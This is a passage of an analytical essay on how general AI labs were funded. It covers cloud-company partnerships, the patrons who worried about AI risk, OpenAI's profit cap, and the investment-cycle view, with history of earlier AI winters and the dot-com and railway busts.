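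Cloud companies also got terms that they could not get through an ordinary customer contract. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and some other contracts required labs to treat a partner's cloud equally with their own services. At least one partnership barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for itself. Such terms make it harder for a lab to reduce its dependence on one investor by turning to another. Anthropic still kept two competing investors, and both reportedly hold non-voting shares.

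The labs received discounts in return, some much larger than certain publicly advertised discounts. The staff could not say whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good ones. Several cloud companies got access to their partners' models and methods. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own models could compete, and another's executives agreed that it made no sense to spend money on building models as well as on funding a lab.

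Knowing what a leading lab will need helps a company decide where to build data centres and which chips to design. One cloud company wrote that its lab let it see those needs several years ahead. Scott and Hood had promised Microsoft's board the same benefit in 2019. Venture funds could not use this knowledge, which helps explain why the largest investments of 2023 came from companies that sell computing.

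The staff's description of the contracts is more reliable than their discussion of the consequences. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but called the section on possible effects speculation and advised readers to skip it. He objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. His criticism does not cast doubt on the discounts, cloud commitments and exclusivity terms, but it is a good reason not to infer from them that these investments were mainly meant to suppress competition.

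### The problem with court exhibits

Lawyers chose most of the documents behind the Microsoft story, and GeekWire warns that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. According to Channels TV, Musk's side intended to use the January 2018 emails to prove that Microsoft paid only once a profit looked possible. Any emails in which executives discussed OpenAI's mission with enthusiasm would have been less useful to that side.

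The trial did not settle what the documents meant. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that in May 2026 the jury found that the main claims had been filed too late, and never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a wrong. One exhibit, a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, is on its own consistent with both sides' accounts. Musk's lawyers offered it as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was betraying its donors. Scott testified that he was asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue those plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman, not Musk.

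The objection is weaker for the email on BERT. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, reports that it emerged from the US government's antitrust case against Google, two years before Musk's case went to trial. Google's lawyers probably submitted it, since its exhibit number begins with DX, a usual label for a defendant's exhibit. They would have wanted to show that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own failings. Musk's lawyers had a different aim, yet the emails they released also show executives anxious about competitors.

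Scott, too, had good reason to stress in the BERT email how far behind Microsoft was, because he wanted approval for a billion-dollar deal. Nadella's reply also suggests that he already favoured the investment. The email is therefore good evidence of which argument Microsoft's leaders found useful, but weaker evidence of what first persuaded Nadella.

The public record alone is enough to confirm the main sequence of events. Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in 2016, lost the Dota project to Google, and came back with $1 billion and an exclusive contract in 2019. Its reasons come from the exhibits, and there is much less evidence of Amazon's and Google's. FTC staff read internal documents from both companies but removed the names from most of what they quoted, so readers can rarely tell which company held which motive.

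### When a competitor stops paying

Microsoft's change of mind also gives some idea of how fast funding can shift. In early 2018 it withdrew from OpenAI after a few months of emails. It returned with a much larger sum 18 months later, after seeing what Google could do. Microsoft's finances had little to do with either decision, so a rich company can withdraw from or return to a lab without any change in its ability to pay.

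Companies that invest because their rivals do also have reason to stop when their rivals stop. In the payoff example, half a billion dollars of the cloud company's expected benefit depends on its competitors wanting the lab. If those competitors gave up on general AI, the investment would no longer make sense, even if nothing had changed at the lab. A company that has built good models of its own may also stop paying for someone else's. Microsoft has since launched its own models, and in 2026 it gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.

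Cloud companies that invest in AI labs get some of the money back as revenue, which discourages them from pulling out quickly. A cloud company that stops funding its lab may lose one of its largest customers. OpenAI, for example, has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* cites figures from May 2026 suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of cloud companies' unfilled orders. The investors therefore have reason to keep funding a struggling lab for a while, but if it fails anyway, they lose both the value of their shares and the revenue.

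Competitors may also replace an investor that steps back. In March 2026 Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware, and began offering OpenAI's models on its cloud soon after Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. Microsoft's executives had feared something like this in January 2018, when they could have kept OpenAI for $35 million to $50 million in credits.

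## The view that early believers carried the field

In 2018, the year Microsoft turned OpenAI down, donors gave the lab nearly $50 million and got no shares in return. Most of it came from a few rich people and their foundations. On this view, people like them kept general AI labs funded until companies and venture funds were ready to invest. They already took general AI seriously, several of them because they feared it, so they didn't need a demonstration or a product.

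### Who paid, and why

Of the five best-known patrons, only Peter Thiel, DeepMind's main backer in 2010, worried that general AI would come too slowly. OpenAI also listed him as a founding donor in 2015.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune at Skype, backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him the technology investor who has arguably done the most about the danger from AI. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that labs would have shareholders who worried about the threat.

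Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that OpenAI began as a non-profit because he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to control the future of AI alone (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). Emails from 2015 support his claim about safety. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes Sam Altman's proposal that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and Musk's reply, "Agree on all."

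Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave through Open Philanthropy, which chose grants for his foundation, Good Ventures, and aimed, among other things, to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and includes many people worried about AI. His trading firm, Alameda Research, was already among OpenAI's donors in 2018.

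### Thirty million dollars for a board seat

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In exchange, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw the lab's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it valued the partnership more than the research the money would buy. It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so a funder trying to reduce the danger was paying for capability research in order to have a say in it.

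Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Because of these ties, Karnofsky knew the lab especially well but would have found it especially hard to judge with detachment.

Benjamin Hoffman (no connection to the investor Reid Hoffman) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, which was really getting approval of its claim to be a safety project. OpenAI's accounts suggest that the money mattered too. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its $10 million a year was between a fifth and a third of the donations OpenAI received in each year from 2017 to 2019.

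### What became of the billion dollars

OpenAI had no investors for its first three years, so it is a test of how much this kind of conviction can achieve. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

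OpenAI's December 2015 announcement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), named Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and three others as funders who had committed $1 billion. It added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The pledge was useful for recruiting researchers to whom Google could offer more money, even if the funders didn't have to pay soon.

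The table uses the non-profit's federal tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $2.6m |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $7.1m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $2.2m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | $30.8m |

Donations over the four years add up to $130.5 million, or 13% of the pledge. Spending fell in 2019 because most of the staff moved to a new company that year. OpenAI (2024) gives a slightly higher total, $137 million in cash, with less than a third from Musk. Small gifts after 2019 probably account for the difference. OpenAI had a motive to play down Musk's part because he was suing it, but Musk gave a similar figure under oath, $38 million. He had claimed on social media in 2023 to have donated $100 million.

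Cloud companies gave almost as much in kind as the donors gave in cash. By OpenAI's count, Microsoft and Google each supplied at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon supplied $1.8 million. Even counting these, OpenAI received about a quarter of the $1 billion pledged, and neither Microsoft nor Google was among the funders who had pledged it.

Musk stopped funding OpenAI because of a dispute over control. In late 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority shareholder. Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control general AI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Musk suspended his quarterly donations while they were still negotiating, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

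When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that he would continue to donate and welcomed new donors, including Tallinn and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. OpenAI wanted $100 million that year and raised half of it. Newell gave 40% of that half, or $20,008,279 according to a court filing quoted in PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. OpenAI's software was learning to play Valve's game Dota 2, so Newell may have had reasons to give besides a belief in general AI.

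Altman recalled "an extremely short runway of cash" in this period, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which is running coverage of the trial. OpenAI's financial accounts support his recollection. Its net assets at the end of 2018 would have covered about 15 days of spending at that year's rate.

### Why donors could not meet the bill

By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build general AI. Its best year of donations had brought in $49.9 million, and raising $10 billion at that rate would have taken 200 years. Even if Musk had given everything he promised, he would have covered only a tenth of the total.

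Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) compares this with United Way, a charity network that collects about $4.6 billion a year. But United Way collects from a very large number of people, while OpenAI depended on a handful, any of whom might quarrel with its managers.

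A donor also has less reason than an investor to give more as the project succeeds, because she owns no shares that become more valuable as the lab's chances improve. Researchers at a non-profit had the same problem, since it couldn't offer them shares and Google could.

### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019, OpenAI responded by creating a company that would pay investors and employees a share of its profits up to a fixed limit. The non-profit controlled the company and would get everything above the limit. OpenAI set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected to offer later investors a lower multiple (OpenAI, 2019).

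Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. The table gives what she and the non-profit receive from her share of the profits.

| Profit earned on her stake | Investor gets | Non-profit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | nothing |
| $1bn | $1bn | nothing |
| $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |

The cap was generous by ordinary standards. DeepMind's first investors had made about fifty times their money, a remarkable return, and OpenAI's could make twice that before reaching the cap. But the cap ruled out bets with very low odds of success. An investor who can make at most 100 times her money can expect to break even only if she thinks success is at least 1% likely. Without a cap, she could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance if she expected success to return 1,000 times her money.

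OpenAI also required investors to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The first round raised over $100 million, almost as much as donors had given in four years. The investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, so an existing donor helped OpenAI move to ordinary finance. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

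The limit began to matter once OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* estimates that first-round investors would have reached it by the time OpenAI was worth $300 billion, if the company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019. That overstates their gains, because OpenAI had sold new stakes since then and each sale shrank the old ones. Still, they were close enough to the limit for it to put off new investors. The caps, a compromise that had let OpenAI move beyond donations, lasted six and a half years, until the company reorganised in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that all shareholders, including the non-profit, now hold ordinary equity.

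### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and wanted to build large models with more attention to safety. Their early backers bought shares that could earn them a large profit, so the backers' motives are less clear than those of OpenAI's donors.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) listed Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the other investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded work on AI risk for years, and the Center, judging by its name, seems to have shared their concern. Schmidt's reasons for investing are less clear.

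Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. His companies supplied about $500 million of it. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center. The company had about 40 employees, so it raised about $14.5 million per employee, more than Google paid per employee for DeepMind.

Both announcements presented the money as safety funding. Anthropic said the second round would pay for large-scale experiments on the safety of models that need a lot of computing. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had described the goal in 2021 as research to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Anthropic thought it had to study the most powerful models to make them safe, so money given out of concern for safety also helped pay to build more capable models.

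### Did fear of AI pay for more AI?

Critics of these patrons argue that worry about AI risk increased funding for AI capabilities. Musk's fear of Google helped create OpenAI, and disagreements over safety at OpenAI helped create Anthropic. Patrons paid for the research that OpenAI could show Microsoft when the company came back in 2019. Anthropic gave Amazon and Google a leading lab to invest in, and OpenAI reportedly hurried the release of ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic.

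Donations to OpenAI up to 2019 and Anthropic's first two rounds came to about $835 million. Between January and October 2023, funders promised the two labs up to $16.45 billion, about twenty times as much. The early money may have helped attract the later money, but the sums alone don't establish that it did.

Defenders of the early patrons reply that large companies would have funded the field anyway. Google had its own neural network team before it bought DeepMind, and in 2017 alone Alphabet covered a DeepMind loss nearly three times what OpenAI's donors gave in four years. Defenders of the Open Philanthropy grant add that OpenAI would have existed without it and would have turned to investors sooner. If so, the patrons may have delayed its shift to commercial funding.

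That is plausible, but in 2018 Microsoft's executives knew OpenAI well and still refused it more credits. If OpenAI had needed investors that year, it would have had a Dota program to show them but no well-known language model. It might have survived by selling a large part of itself cheaply, as DeepMind did in 2010, or by joining Tesla, as Musk proposed. Large companies would still have built language models, since Google already was, but Microsoft might have had no independent lab to back.

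Tallinn's hope of displacing indifferent money also depends on whether other investors would have supplied the money anyway. Suppose a lab wants $100 million and indifferent investors would supply all of it. If a worried patron buys $20 million of the shares, he displaces $20 million of their money. The lab still raises $100 million but has one more shareholder who cares about safety. If the others would supply only $60 million, his purchase displaces nothing and raises the total to $80 million, so he helps carry the field and speeds up the work he fears.

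Tallinn thinks his plan failed. He told Semafor that people who worried privately about the technology avoided any public steps to address it. His investments had not led to the caution he wanted, whether or not they had displaced other investors' money.

It is hard to see who besides Bankman-Fried's companies would have invested $500 million in Anthropic in April 2022. Inflection, founded that year, raised about $200 million before its large round of June 2023, less than a third of what Anthropic got from its first two rounds. Anthropic's own next round, six months after ChatGPT came out, brought in less than Bankman-Fried's companies had supplied a year earlier, although Google also invested outside that round. Later founders from OpenAI, such as Mira Murati, had no trouble raising money, but Inflection is a fairer comparison because Murati raised hers in 2025, when ChatGPT had already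 shown investors that there were customers.

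## The view that this is an investment cycle

The $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic in April 2022 came from a cryptocurrency boom. Proponents of the cycle view think most of the money for general AI had a similar origin. In their view, investors had more capital than they could safely earn a return on, so they put some of it into labs they would once have turned away, and they will withdraw it when conditions change. The other explanations depend on something particular to general AI, such as a demonstration or a worried patron, while this one would apply about as well to other industries, such as electric scooters.

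### Cheap money

Central banks held interest rates close to zero for most of the period between the 2008 financial crisis and early 2022. Low rates make distant profits worth more today. A promise of $1 billion in ten years is worth $1 billion now if safe bonds pay nothing, and $614 million if they pay 5%. Low rates also push pension funds and university endowments, which need to earn a return, towards riskier assets such as venture capital funds. American venture investment in 2021 was roughly ten times its 2010 level.

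The dates fit this view reasonably well. Hassabis was looking for DeepMind's first investors when venture capital had barely recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic raised about $700 million in 2021 and early 2022, near the top of the market.

The cycle view depends on extra money going to more unusual start-ups, not just more of the same kind, and there is good evidence that it does. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004. They measured how busy the market was by the number of other start-ups that got their first funding in the same quarter. A start-up funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% in a quiet one (the 25th).

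Careless investing could explain the extra failures, but not the bigger successes. Among the companies that reached the stock market, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, in a sample where the typical company was worth $151 million. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Investors in busy quarters seem to have backed riskier companies, not just worse ones. The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's own choices in busy and quiet times, although the bigger successes were clear only for experienced investors.

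Busy quarters might just be times when inventors have exciting ideas. To separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas, the two economists looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often old manufacturers, so their fundraising should have little to do with new technology. But pension funds tend to put money into buyouts and venture capital together, so buyout fundraising does affect how much venture investors have to spend. Measured this way, the effect of extra money on risk-taking was larger. The method fails if general optimism increases both buyout fundraising and daring inventions, which is hard to rule out in the late 1990s. The basic pattern did hold when they dropped the quarters with the most extreme activity.

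Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, plus more radical projects. A company that proposed in 2010 to solve intelligence, with no product, was about as radical as a project could be. But none of the 12,285 start-ups was a general AI lab, and a broad shift towards novelty can't explain why general AI in particular got billions.

### Why investors watch one another

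In October 2008 Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, emailed a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble. He was worried about financing risk, the danger that a sound company fails because nobody funds its next round. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) model this risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. In their model, no investor panics and there is always enough capital for every worthwhile project, but sound companies can still run out of money because each investor's decision depends on what she expects the next investor to do.

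Suppose a lab needs $100 million for a year of research. At the end of the year there is a 50% chance that a large company wants to buy it, a 20% chance that the research has plainly failed, and a 30% chance that the results are unclear. If the results are unclear, the lab needs another $100 million for a second year, again with a 50% chance of finding a buyer.

The price depends on what the lab could do instead of selling. If it could raise another round, it can hold out for $300 million. If nobody will fund it, it must sell or close, and the buyer needs to pay only $100 million.

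| Expected gain or loss over two rounds | Investors expect others to fund the lab | Investors expect nobody to |
|---|---|---|
| First year's research | −$100m | −$100m |
| Sale after the first year (50%) | +$150m | +$50m |
| Second year's research (30%) | −$30m | none |
| Sale after the second year (15%) | +$45m | none |
| Total | +$65m | −$50m |

The researchers, their ideas and their odds are the same in both columns. An investor considering only the second round faces the same choice. She can pay $100 million for an even chance of $300 million in one column, or for an even chance of $100 million in the other. She refuses the $100 million chance, so everyone who expected her to refuse was right.

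The drop in the sale price is essential. If buyers paid $300 million whatever the market was like, each round would be worth $50 million on its own. An investor would then fund the first year even if she expected no second, and by the same reasoning somebody would fund the second. If buyers always paid $180 million, each round would lose $10 million and nobody should fund either. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove that the fear of a funding drought can stop a rational investor only if that fear damages the company's prospects now. Their examples of such damage are a weaker bargaining position, nervous employees who leave and customers who delay their purchases. AI labs are unusually exposed to departures because their researchers can move quickly.

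In their full model, the lab can keep needing money indefinitely. The model assumes a required return of 10% and an 80% chance that the market stays as it is, whether open or shut. With the odds and prices above, the first round is worth about $23 million in an open market and minus $35 million in a shut one.

A richer investor doesn't necessarily solve this. If she sets aside $200 million to cover both years, she will still expect to lose $50 million by continuing when the second year comes, so she will keep the money. Buyers know this and offer the low price from the start. The exception is an investor rich enough never to need anybody else. At a 10% return she would need $1 billion, which yields $100 million a year for ever. By the same rule, a lab that loses $14 billion a year, as OpenAI expected to in 2026, needs a backer prepared to devote $140 billion to it, which very few companies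 could do.

The lab can also raise both years' money at the start. It then has a strong bargaining position in the first year, and even in a shut market it is worth $15 million instead of minus $50 million. That figure already subtracts the $20 million that investors lose on average because the founders will probably spend the second $100 million even if the research fails. For a lab with a 40% chance of a buyer and a 50% chance of failure, this waste is too great. That lab is worth $22 million in an open market but minus $36 million in a shut one, even with two years' cash.

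The most experimental projects therefore depend most on open markets, because investors want to keep the right to stop funding them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf contrast a coal power station, whose builders can raise all the money on the first day, with a new kind of biofuel plant that has to be shown to work in a pilot first. General AI research is much more like the biofuel plant. In a later model by Parry, venture funding is also biased against projects with long horizons.

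How much the investment-cycle view explains depends on how strongly it is stated. *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, an early draft by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011), proposed that financial markets "drive innovation bubbles". The later version claimed only that very novel technologies "may need" hot markets to get started. The weaker claim is easier to defend for general AI, since DeepMind started in a cold market, though it nearly missed its payroll.

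### AI funding in the 1970s

Funding for AI had dried up before, though the first case is less clear-cut than its reputation. By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which had paid for much of the country's main AI lab at Edinburgh, was worried that the field wasn't delivering. Royal Society (2025) describes how the council asked James Lighthill, an eminent mathematician with no expertise in AI, for a report, supposedly to get an unbiased view. Lighthill spent 39 days on it, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from archives that the council had given him a preliminary steer.

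Lighthill (1973) approved of work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but objected to the ambitious research meant to join the two into a general science of intelligence. One of his complaints, which Agar quotes, was that the "combinatorial explosion" cancelled the benefit of faster computers. If a program has ten choices at every step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead.

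According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, British AI research afterwards continued at only a few universities, and large-scale funding returned ten years later, in 1983, with the government's £350 million Alvey programme. Lighthill insisted in 1982 that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

In America the main funder was the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s. Technology's Stories gives the familiar account that the agency began to cut AI funding once it was clear that the pioneers had promised too much. The best-documented cut was to speech recognition. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to build a system that could understand continuous speech, and planned to fund a second five years after that. One program, HARPY, came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled in advance how to run the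 tests. The agency's managers decided the project had failed and dropped the second half. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

But National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, which tells this story, also finds that funding for the three leading university centres did not "diminish much". The agency asked them for more reports and for work more relevant to the military, partly because Congress had restricted what the military could fund. It also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular.

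Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* goes further and argues that the 1970s were a decade of steady growth. Membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, so a few elite labs could have suffered while the field grew. Still, the episode is weak evidence of a general collapse and better evidence that a field with only one or two funders can lose a whole programme to a single decision.

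### Lisp machines and expert systems

The evidence for the bust of the late 1980s is much stronger. The boom before it was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out the parts for each customer's order, and said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Some start-ups sold expert-system software, and others sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred.

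Governments joined in because they feared Japan, which had announced a national project to build a new generation of computers. US federal funding for AI research, including DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the defence programme collapsed, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything called AI. He thought this unlikely, and some people were already calling the scenario the "AI winter". *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that this more or less happened by the end of the decade.

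Symbolics, founded in 1980 by researchers from MIT's AI lab, was the largest Lisp machine company. Its product sales were $101.6 million in fiscal 1986, $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, according to *Symbolics, Inc* by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues. Product sales fell by 45% over that period, but total revenue fell by 29% because income from training and consulting grew. Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics laid off 160 people, 17% of its staff, after AI software companies quickly moved to rewrite their tools for ordinary computers. Sun's general-purpose workstations had become good enough to run those tools.

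Customers lost interest in expert systems for a different reason. They were meant to save on experts, but maintaining the systems required new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, and few other companies could afford that.

Neither cause has much to do with the supply of money. Symbolics was losing sales in 1987 while federal AI funding was still rising, and its managers were fighting over strategy. DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987 because the technology had disappointed, though budget cuts contributed. The AI winter that followed lasted about two decades, according to Communications of the ACM. Some funding did decline gradually, however. DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

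The research remained useful after the companies had failed. Two students from the cancelled 1970s speech project later founded Dragon Systems, which released a general dictation program in 1990 and one that recognized continuous speech in 1997. Work that DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon University alongside the military vehicle became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

### Venture capital, telecoms and railways

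Booms outside AI were far larger, and there are better records of how fast spending fell after them. The figures in the last three rows are rounded, and estimates for the railways vary.

| What fell | High point | Low point | Fall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's speech project | $3m a year, 1971–76 | nothing, 1976 | all of it | one decision |
| Symbolics' product sales | $101.6m, fiscal 1986 | $55.6m, fiscal 1988 | 45% | 2 years, perhaps with more to come |
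| US venture capital investment | $105bn, 2000 | $20bn, 2003 | 80% | 3 years |
| US telecoms capital expenditure | 2000 | 2003 | about half | 3 years |
| British railway building | £44m, 1847 | about £10m, early 1850s | about three-quarters | 4 to 5 years |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Venture investment began to fall within months of the index and dropped by about 60% in 2001. It could fall this quickly because venture investors fund companies in stages, and an investor who has paid for one round has no obligation to pay for the next.

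British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, but spending on construction kept rising for two years after the peak. Investors had paid a small deposit on each share and were legally bound to pay the rest when the company called for it. Many were still paying for lines they no longer believed in when a financial panic struck in October 1847 and the Bank of England's interest rate reached 8%. Telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable could stop ordering more of it fairly quickly, but they still had to repay the debt. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in July 2002.

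Funding that nobody has yet promised can therefore disappear fastest. A lab that depends on a new funding round every year is exposed in much the same way as a dot-com company was. A lab whose backers have signed construction contracts is more like a railway, and its spending could keep rising for a while after investors lost confidence.

Each boom also left infrastructure that later users got cheaply. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and more than 6,000 by 1850. Most of the long-distance fibre that American companies laid in the late 1990s was still unused in 2002, but it later carried internet traffic at low prices. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so an AI bust would leave behind less usable equipment than the railway boom did.

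The dot-com boom also left some very good companies. Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, when internet search already looked crowded, and its stake was worth $4 billion in 2005. David Cowan, a partner at the rival firm Bessemer, passed up a chance to meet Google's founders when they were renting his friend's garage. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

### What happened when money became expensive

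If the cycle view is right, venture funding should fall when interest rates rise, and the most experimental projects should lose the most. This can be tested because the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from close to zero in March 2022 to above 5% by July 2023, the fastest increase in four decades.

The first half of the prediction came true. Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up deals, counted about $681 billion of venture funding worldwide in 2021, $462 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023, a fall of 58% in two years. Private investment in AI as a whole also fell, by about a quarter in 2022 and another 7% in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field.

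Investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, rose even as total AI investment shrank. The AI Index put it at about $3 billion in 2022 and $25.2 billion in 2023. Generative AI is not the same as general AI, and many companies in the category have modest aims. But the three leading independent labs alone secured promises of up to $17.75 billion between January and October 2023, so they must account for much of the increase. If cheap money had been the main reason for backing these labs, their funding should have fallen sharply in 2023, when money was no longer cheap.

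A defender of the cycle view can point out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which don't depend on venture funds, made $16 billion of those promises through their own deals. Microsoft held around $100 billion in cash and short-term investments, and earned more interest on them as rates rose. In the financing-risk model, investors that can fund a project alone are the ones that should keep investing in bad times. Large venture rounds, by contrast, were harder to find, and Anthropic's round of May 2023 was smaller than its previous one.

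By 2023 the labs had found richer funders than venture investors, which is mostly what the rivalry view would predict. Their funding that year is therefore not proof that venture investors would have kept funding general AI through a downturn. Cloud companies may owe some of their wealth to the same long boom, since many of their customers were start-ups funded by venture capital, but that is a remote cause, and it doesn't explain why they chose AI.

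Falling share prices didn't stop those companies from spending either. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, yet its capital expenditure rose by about two-thirds that year, to $32 billion. It then cut that spending by about an eighth in 2023. Meta's spending resembles that of the railways more than that of the dot-coms, although Meta was using its own profits and nobody could oblige it to continue.

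### A boom that narrows

The best reply for the cycle view is that booms often narrow before they end. Nervous investors stop funding most companies and concentrate on the few they expect others to keep funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict something like this: when financing risk is high, fewer experimental companies get money, but those that do get more relative to their spending, so that they can last until funding is easier to raise. They cite anecdotal reports that in 2009 some investors would fund a company only if it took an unusually large sum relative to its yearly needs. On this reading, the large AI deals of 2023 were a result of the funding shortage, and their size was weak evidence of investors' confidence.

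Growth has narrowed like this before. The Nasdaq rose 86% in 1999, although shares in about half the companies in the S&P 500 fell that year. Federal AI funding narrowed in a similar way before the AI winter. Funding for the Strategic Computing programme grew from $92 million in 1987 to $115 million in 1988, while other federal AI funding fell from $165 million to $159 million. DARPA had just abandoned the programme's flagship project.

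Venture funding after 2023 fits the description. By Crunchbase's count, total funding rose only about 3% in 2024, while funding for AI companies rose by more than 80% to over $100 billion, so other companies together received less than the year before. Money in general was not abundant, and AI was taking a growing share of it.

This reply fits almost any pattern of investment, since money spread across many companies counts as evidence of a boom and money concentrated in a few counts as evidence that the boom is about to end. Investment would also narrow if investors had correctly worked out which technology mattered, as they would have by abandoning horse-drawn coaches for railways. Concentration does make total funding more sensitive to a change of mind, because most of it comes from a few funders and goes to a few labs, as was also true of AI research in the 1970s.

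Defenders of the current spending answer that investors' favourite companies now have paying customers, which most dot-com companies lacked. That is a real difference from 2000, but a smaller one from 1987. Symbolics had customers too, along with a technology that experts admired and more than $100 million in annual product sales. It lost nearly half of those sales in two years, largely because a cheaper machine had become good enough.

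## Where the explanations disagree, and what the dates show

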